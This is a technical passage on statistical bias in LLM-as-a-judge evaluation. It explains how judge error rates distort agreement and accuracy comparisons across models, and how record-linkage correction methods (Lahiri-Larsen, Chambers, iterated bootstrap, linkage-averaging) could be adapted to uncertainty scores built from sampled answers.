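A judge's error rates can differ between models, so reusing the rates from one model's audit can bias the corrected average for another. Suppose a judge's sensitivity is 0.95 on the audited model's answers but 0.90 on a new model's, perhaps because the new model writes longer ones. Both models have a true agreement of 0.85, and specificity is 0.98 for both. The new model's observed agreement is 0.768, and correcting it with the audited model's error rates gives 0.804. The new model then looks 4.6 points less consistent than the audited one, though they are equally consistent.

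More generally, the error in the corrected rate is

[(change in Se)·A + (change in false-match rate)·(1 − A)]/J

so the weaker the judge was on the old model, the more a given change distorts the result.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how bad this can get. He compared the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was really 4.8 points better. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's:

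| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to 0.528 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 0.149 | 0.059 to 0.237 |

Sharing error rates between models more than doubled the error in an already wrong result and gave an interval that seemed to rule out the true value. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ identified the correct leader but overstated its lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, and treating a clear difference as a reason not to share error rates.

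The problem also affects successive versions of one system. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied 20 pairs of coding agents, most of them an older and a newer release. Tests run on their code provided the true success rates. Correcting the newer agent's score with the judge's error rates on the older agent raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Li also notes that rechecking a judge on a fixed set of old answers can show whether the judge has changed, but not whether it handles the new answers equally well.

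A judge's average sensitivity can differ between models even if it treats their answers the same way. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.98 for pairs of short answers and 0.80 for pairs of long ones, whichever model wrote them. Its average sensitivity is then 0.944 for a model with 80% short pairs and 0.872 for a model with 40%. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proves the general rule that the shift in sensitivity equals the covariance between how many times as common each kind of case has become and how accurately the judge handles it.

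If the judge's error rates vary only because of answer length, the auditor can measure them separately for short and long answers, correct each group and combine the results, as Lee and colleagues suggest. Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote is not a general solution, because it can widen the gap between easy and hard cases. With three independent runs, a sensitivity of 0.80 rises to 0.90, but one of 0.40 falls to 0.35.

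The safest course is to label fresh answers from both models to the same questions, though using the judge may then save little work. Li found that, with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval for the difference between two agents by only 5%.

### What a correct average can hide

An audit can give the right overall average and still make a comparison within the data worse. Take the earlier example in which the true agreement is 0.80 when the model is right and 0.40 when it is wrong, while the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 and 0.7 respectively. If 70% of the questions are answered correctly, an audit of all of them finds a sensitivity of 0.865. Using that figure for both groups gives:

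| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True agreement | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Observed | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

The overall average is now exact, but the gap between right and wrong answers is further from the truth than before.

Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend auditing the final result as well as the verdicts. They ranked seven uncertainty scores by AUROC, first using human correctness labels and then using each automatic judge's labels. Judges with nearly the same F1 could produce quite different rankings. The best scores usually lost the most AUROC when automatic labels replaced human ones. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 under human labels, but even with the better judges' labels it was 0.11 lower on average. About 100 labelled answers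 per combination of model and question set were enough to tell good judges from bad ones.

This kind of correction cannot repair the score of a single question, because it adjusts for the judge's average error rates, and the judge's errors on one question can differ from those averages. If ten answers are unanimous and the judge makes no mistakes, the observed agreement is 1, and Rogan-Gladen corrects this to (1 − 0.02)/0.93 ≈ 1.05. If the judge wrongly separates one answer from the other nine, the observed rate is 0.80 and the corrected rate is 0.84, the same as for a real nine-to-one split.

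The correction also applies the same linear formula to every question's consistency score, so it doesn't change their ranking. AUROC stays the same, and a system that escalates the least consistent 20% of questions escalates the same ones as before.

Even averages over many questions are unreliable if the judge's score determines which questions are included. Questions with an observed agreement of 1 contain no missed matches, because any missed match would have lowered the score. Correcting their average for a typical number of missed matches would raise it above 1, even though the only errors they can contain are false matches. A calibration plot also groups questions by observed confidence, so each bin needs its own human labels.

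## Correction methods from the analysis of linked records

Researchers often link two files to fit a model, for example to relate people's incomes in one file to their health in the other. A wrong link pairs a person's income with someone else's health record. Besides the corrections for averages in the previous section, statisticians have developed methods that correct the estimated relationship between two variables.

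### Why wrong links flatten a slope

Suppose one file contains x and the other contains y, and y rises by β on average for each unit of x. With correct links, linear regression estimates β as the covariance of x and y (how much they vary together) divided by the variance of x:

slope = Cov(x, y)/Var(x)

Now suppose a share q of the links are wrong at random, so that each attaches the y of an unrelated person. Among these pairs, x and y have no covariance. The variance of x stays the same, so

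estimated slope = (1 − q)β

If 20% of the links are wrong, a true slope of 2 is estimated as 1.6. This shrinkage toward zero is called attenuation, and collecting more data does not reduce it.

Wrong links are rarely random in practice. A program that links people by age and region tends to confuse people of similar age, who may also have similar incomes. Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, give a more general formula, in which the estimated slope is (1 − q) times the slope among true links plus q times the slope among false ones. If the slope among false links is 0.5 instead of 0, the estimate in the example is 1.7.

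A stricter threshold for linking reduces attenuation but leaves more people out, and those who remain may be unusual. Rentsch, Harron and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of linkage quality on inferences drawn from analyses*, measured both effects in rural Tanzania. They followed 405 people newly diagnosed with HIV, either in a clinic or in a village survey, and compared how quickly the two groups registered for care. Fieldworkers had established the true links by talking to clinic patients while searching the records. The researchers then linked the same people automatically at four thresholds:

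| Links used | People | False links | Hazard ratio, clinic against survey | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True links | 405 | – | 4.98 | 3.34 to 7.42 |
| Minimum threshold | 405 | 39% | 2.76 | 1.73 to 4.41 |
| Low | 359 | 35% | 3.32 | 2.00 to 5.51 |
| Medium | 235 | 25% | 2.37 | 0.96 to 5.87 |
| High | 106 | 10% | 1.70 | 0.17 to 16.87 |

A hazard ratio of 4.98 means that people diagnosed in a clinic registered at about five times the rate of the others. The attenuation formula is for linear regression, but applying it to the logarithm of the hazard ratio predicts a hazard ratio of 2.7 at the minimum threshold, close to the observed 2.76. At the high threshold it predicts 4.2, far above the observed 1.70. With so few people left, chance could explain that gap. Selection probably contributed too, because whether the program linked a person was related both to where they were diagnosed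 and to whether they registered.

### From Neter to Chambers

In 1965, Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan studied how mismatched records distort estimates of response error, the gap between what people tell a survey and the truth. In 1993, Scheuren and Winkler proposed correcting a regression with the weights that the linking program gives to possible matches. Tsui, Dasylva and Chu report in *Optimal Estimating Equation for Logistic Regression with Linked Data* (2017) that this correction worked well in simulations but left some bias. Lahiri and Larsen removed the bias in 2005 for two files that contain exactly the same people.

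Their method requires a table of probabilities, Q. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the y linked to person i really belongs to person j. Take three people with x values of 1, 2 and 3 and a true relationship of y = 2x. The program links all three correctly 70% of the time, and each of the three possible swaps between two people happens 10% of the time. Each person then has the right y with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1:

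| Person | x | True y | Average linked y | Qx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The last column averages the x values with the same probabilities. For person 1, it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. Regressing the average linked y on x gives a slope of 2.8/2 = 1.4, which is too low. The Lahiri-Larsen estimator uses Qx in place of x and gives 2.8/1.4 = 2. In matrix form, with X for the table of predictors and y* for the linked responses, it is

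β̂ = (XᵀQᵀQX)⁻¹XᵀQᵀy*

(The slope shrinks by a factor of 0.7 here, not 0.8, because in such a small file a wrong link always brings in a y from the other two people. In a large file the factor would be close to 0.8.)

The estimator is right only on average over the possible linkages. When the program links everyone correctly, the estimator gives 4/1.4 ≈ 2.86, and when the program swaps persons 1 and 3, it gives −2.86. The four possible results, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 2. The method also assumes that, among people with the same x, the chance of a wrong link does not depend on y.

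Outside researchers seldom have a probability for every pair. In 2009, Chambers simplified the problem by assuming that every link within a block of records has the same probability λ of being correct, and that a wrong link is equally likely to go to any other record in the block. One number per block then determines Q. The three-person table has this form, with λ = 0.8.

An audit can supply λ. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) describes a simulation that checks a random half of each block and sets λ to the share of correct links, capped at (n − 1)/n for a block of n records. The cap avoids treating a block as free of errors merely because the audit found none.

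Bukke and Slawski (2025), in *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis*, tested these estimators on simulated data with two blocks, in which 28% and 97% of the links were correct. The slope estimate from ordinary regression was off by about 14%. Four corrections of the Chambers type, including Lahiri-Larsen, were off by less than 0.2% when given the true values of λ. Their 95% intervals were wider than necessary, containing the true slope 98% to 100% of the time.

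Accurate probabilities do not help much if they carry little information. *Estimation in exponential family Regression based on linked data* (2020) considers the extreme case in which links within a block are completely random. Qx is then the block's average x for everyone in it, so precision depends on the number of blocks, not the number of records in each. *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020) cites evidence that bias correction works less well in logistic regression, which models yes-or-no outcomes, and that removing the bias completely requires accounting for missed matches.

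### Repeating the linkage errors

Another approach estimates the bias by making the same kind of errors again. Tam, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On linkage bias-correction for estimators using iterated bootstraps*, start from a program that compares records on fields such as name, sex and address. For each field, the program has estimated how often it agrees for true matches and for non-matches. The correction works as follows:

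1. For every pair of records, a simulation redraws whether each field agrees. It uses the probabilities for true matches if the program had linked the pair, and those for non-matches otherwise.
2. The program links the two files again from the simulated comparisons.
3. The researcher refits the model and repeats the process many times.
4. The average change from the original estimate is the estimated bias, which the researcher subtracts.

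If θ̂ is the original estimate and θ* is the average estimate after relinking, the corrected value is 2θ̂ − θ*. Suppose wrong links reduce a slope of 2 to 1.6, and relinking reduces it by another 20%, to 1.28. The corrected slope is 2(1.6) − 1.28 = 1.92. This is still below 2 because the simulation started from a slope that was already too small.

Relinking the simulated files gives a third value, θ** = 1.024, and a better correction, 3θ̂ − 3θ* + θ** = 1.984. A further round gives 1.997. Each round also adds variance, so Tam and colleagues stop when another round makes no detectable difference.

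A test of the method used 27 medical devices and related the hormone left in each device to the hours a person had worn it. The true slope was −0.057. Simulated linkage errors changed the estimate to −0.042, and the correction brought it to −0.058. This was a single simulated linkage with known agreement probabilities, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

They then linked two Australian labour surveys, from 2008 and 2012, for the state of Tasmania. The files had about 33,000 and 32,000 records, giving over a billion possible pairs, of which they estimated that only 1,446 were true matches. In the linked data, the odds of being employed in 2012 were 7.1 times as high for people employed in 2008 as for others. The correction raised this odds ratio to 9.8, with a 95% interval of about 9.1 to 10.6.

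Nobody knows the true links, so the result can't be checked. The published interval is also far too narrow. The analysis used a tenth of the linked pairs, about 145 people. Even with perfect links and the most favourable split between groups, a sample of that size would give an interval of about 4.6 to 21 around an odds ratio of 9.8. The published interval evidently leaves out sampling error.

### Letting errors depend on the data

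The relationship between x and y can itself help identify wrong links. If income in 2008 predicts income in 2010 closely, a linked pair far from the regression line is suspicious. Bukke and Slawski build on a model that treats each linked pair as either correct, in which case y follows the regression, or wrong, in which case y comes from some other record. The program alternates between two steps:

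1. Using the current line, it calculates the probability that each link is wrong.
2. It refits the line, giving suspicious pairs less weight, and re-estimates how the error rate depends on other variables.

The earlier version assumed that linkage errors were unrelated to x and y. The new one lets the error rate depend on x. If records with low x are linked wrongly more often, the y values in wrong links will resemble those that belong to low x, and the model accounts for this. In simulations where about 30% of links were wrong, mostly at low x, the 95% intervals contained the true slope 68% of the time with the earlier version and 98% of the time with the new one.

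On real incomes, the results were less consistent. Bukke and Slawski took 1,000 correctly linked people from an Italian household survey and deliberately mismatched some of them. The slope with the true links was 0.81:

| Share mismatched | No correction | Earlier version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 15% | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

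With 5% or 15% of links wrong, making no correction was better than using either method. When 5% were wrong, the new version's coefficients implied that about a quarter or more were. Some people's incomes really change sharply in two years, and the model probably classified many of their links as wrong. An upper limit on the error rate brought the earlier version's estimate down to 0.82, so even a rough audit would have helped.

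The model also can't handle errors that depend on y among people with the same x. Bukke and Slawski explain that even a researcher who knew exactly which links were wrong would then need further assumptions to recover the relationship for the mismatched people.

### Averaging over plausible linkages

The methods so far start from one set of links. A Bayesian linking program can instead produce many plausible sets, each with a probability. As Binette and Steorts describe, Sadinle proposed "linkage-averaging" in 2018 for estimating the size of a population. The researcher computes the estimate for each plausible linkage and averages the results. The spread of the results shows how much uncertainty about the links affects the estimate.

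A joint model estimates the links and the regression together. In the model from Steorts, Tancredi and Liseo (2018), *Generalized Bayesian Record Linkage and Regression with Exact Error Propagation*, pairs that fit the regression badly become less likely to be links. The researchers tested it on 500 synthetic records of 450 people. In one experiment, the single best linkage included three false matches, which lowered the estimated slope. The joint model made fewer false matches and gave nearly the same slope as the true links.

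Binette and Steorts point out that joint modeling requires a new model for each new analysis, so researchers have to repeat the linking, which is the most computationally intensive part. With linkage-averaging, they can use the same set of plausible linkages for every later analysis.

Both approaches depend on the program's probabilities being right. Robach and colleagues linked two waves of the Italian survey for one region, where they knew the true links. At the threshold they chose, the program's probabilities implied that 2% of the links were false, but 16% were. They suspect that the model was overconfident because it treated occupation and sex as independent. A separate check, which adds synthetic people to one file and counts how many the program links, estimated that 10% of the links were false.

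### Ten answers with one doubtful pair

Averaging over linkages applies directly to sampled answers, because a score such as entropy can be computed for any grouping of them. Suppose a model is asked ten times what the poet John Keats died of. It answers "tuberculosis" six times, "pneumonia" three times and "consumption" once. "Consumption" is an old name for tuberculosis, but the judge gives the two only a 0.7 probability of meaning the same. It gives every other pair a probability of 0 or 1.

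| Grouping | Probability | Agreement rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Average | – | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The program can report an entropy of 0.70 with a range of 0.61 to 0.90. A yes-or-no judge with a threshold of 0.5 would give only 0.61, without a range. If the system escalates questions with an entropy above 0.8, it would not escalate this one based on the average, but an operator could also see a 30% chance that the entropy is above the threshold. Graded scores like those in kernel language entropy also use the 0.7 probability that the answers match, but they return a single number without a range.

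When several pairs are doubtful, the groupings must respect transitivity, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. Suppose three wordings each have a probability of 0.7 of matching each of the others. Treating the three verdicts as independent gives a 44% probability that exactly two pairs match, which transitivity rules out. Removing those combinations and rescaling the rest gives a probability of 0.61 that all three wordings match, 0.34 that exactly one pair matches, and 0.05 that none match. The same calculation is feasible for ten answers, which can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

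The program should count each distinct wording only once. "Consumption" forms a pair with each of the six copies of "tuberculosis". Multiplying the probabilities of all six pairs would weigh 0.7⁶ against 0.3⁶ and give a probability of 0.994 that the two answers match. The range would almost disappear, although the judge had made only one uncertain comparison. Paraphrases cause a milder version of the same problem, because a judge that misjudges one paraphrase is likely to misjudge similar ones.

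The judge's probability of 0.7 must also be accurate. If people labelled many pairs that the judge scored at 0.7 and found that 95% of them matched, the average entropy for the Keats question should be 0.63. Averaging can't reveal an error the judge is confident about. If the judge gives KRAS G12C and G12D a 0.99 probability of meaning the same, nearly every plausible grouping will merge them.

### Adapting the other corrections

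The tests described above used databases or simulated records, so their results may not hold for model answers. The regression methods also need changes, because they assume links between two files. When a judge wrongly separates two answers to a question, the question's agreement rate changes, so the error is in the predictor, x. The question keeps its own correctness label rather than receiving another question's.

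This can change the direction of the bias. Suppose a researcher regresses correctness on the agreement rate across many questions, and the judge's error rates are the same for right and wrong answers. Let V be the variance of true agreement across questions, N the variance of the random noise that the judge adds, and J the slope used in the Rogan-Gladen correction, Se + Sp − 1. Then

estimated slope = β × J·V/(J²·V + N)

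With V = 0.09 and N = 0.01, a judge with J = 0.93 makes the slope 5% too small, but the strict judge from earlier sections, with J = 0.78, makes it 8% too large. Wrong verdicts narrow the spread of agreement rates, which steepens the line, while random noise flattens it. A researcher who assumed the slope was attenuated and scaled it up would therefore make the strict judge's result less accurate.

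The Lahiri-Larsen idea of replacing x with an average can still work. Instead of Q, the program needs the probability of each possible grouping of a question's answers. It would replace each agreement rate with its average over those groupings, such as 0.49 for the Keats question, and then fit the regression. This removes the bias if the probabilities are accurate and the judge's errors do not otherwise depend on correctness.

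The model by Steorts and colleagues fits sampled answers better, since it allows any number of records in one file to refer to the same person. But it treats records as distorted copies of fixed fields, such as name and date of birth, so a version for answers would need a different account of how one meaning can be worded in many ways.

Joint estimation would be risky for testing a confidence score. If the model assumes that agreement predicts correctness, it will give more weight to groupings in which right answers agree and wrong ones do not. The score would then look better partly because the model used the correctness labels to form the groups. Linkage-averaging avoids this by forming the groups without the labels.

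Bootstrap correction can be adapted for average entropy by simulating the judge's errors on the groups it has already found. In the earlier example, the judge fails to match 5% of answers with anything. On questions where the model always gives the same answer, the true entropy is 0, but the judge's groups give 0.16 on average. Applying the same error rate to those groups again and subtracting the average increase lowers the average to about 0.01. The corrected entropies of individual questions are still wrong, as they are with Rogan-Gladen. A question whose ten answers the judge put in one group gets −0.16, which is impossible, and a question whose answers it split into groups of nine and one gets 0.19.

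Some research on language models does link two files, and the original regression methods apply to it with little change. For example, to test whether a model knows less about obscure people, a researcher might link the person named in each question to an encyclopedia page and regress the model's accuracy on the page's number of readers. If 10% of the links went to random pages, the estimated effect of fame would be about 10% too small. The researcher could audit a few hundred links to estimate the λ needed to correct it.
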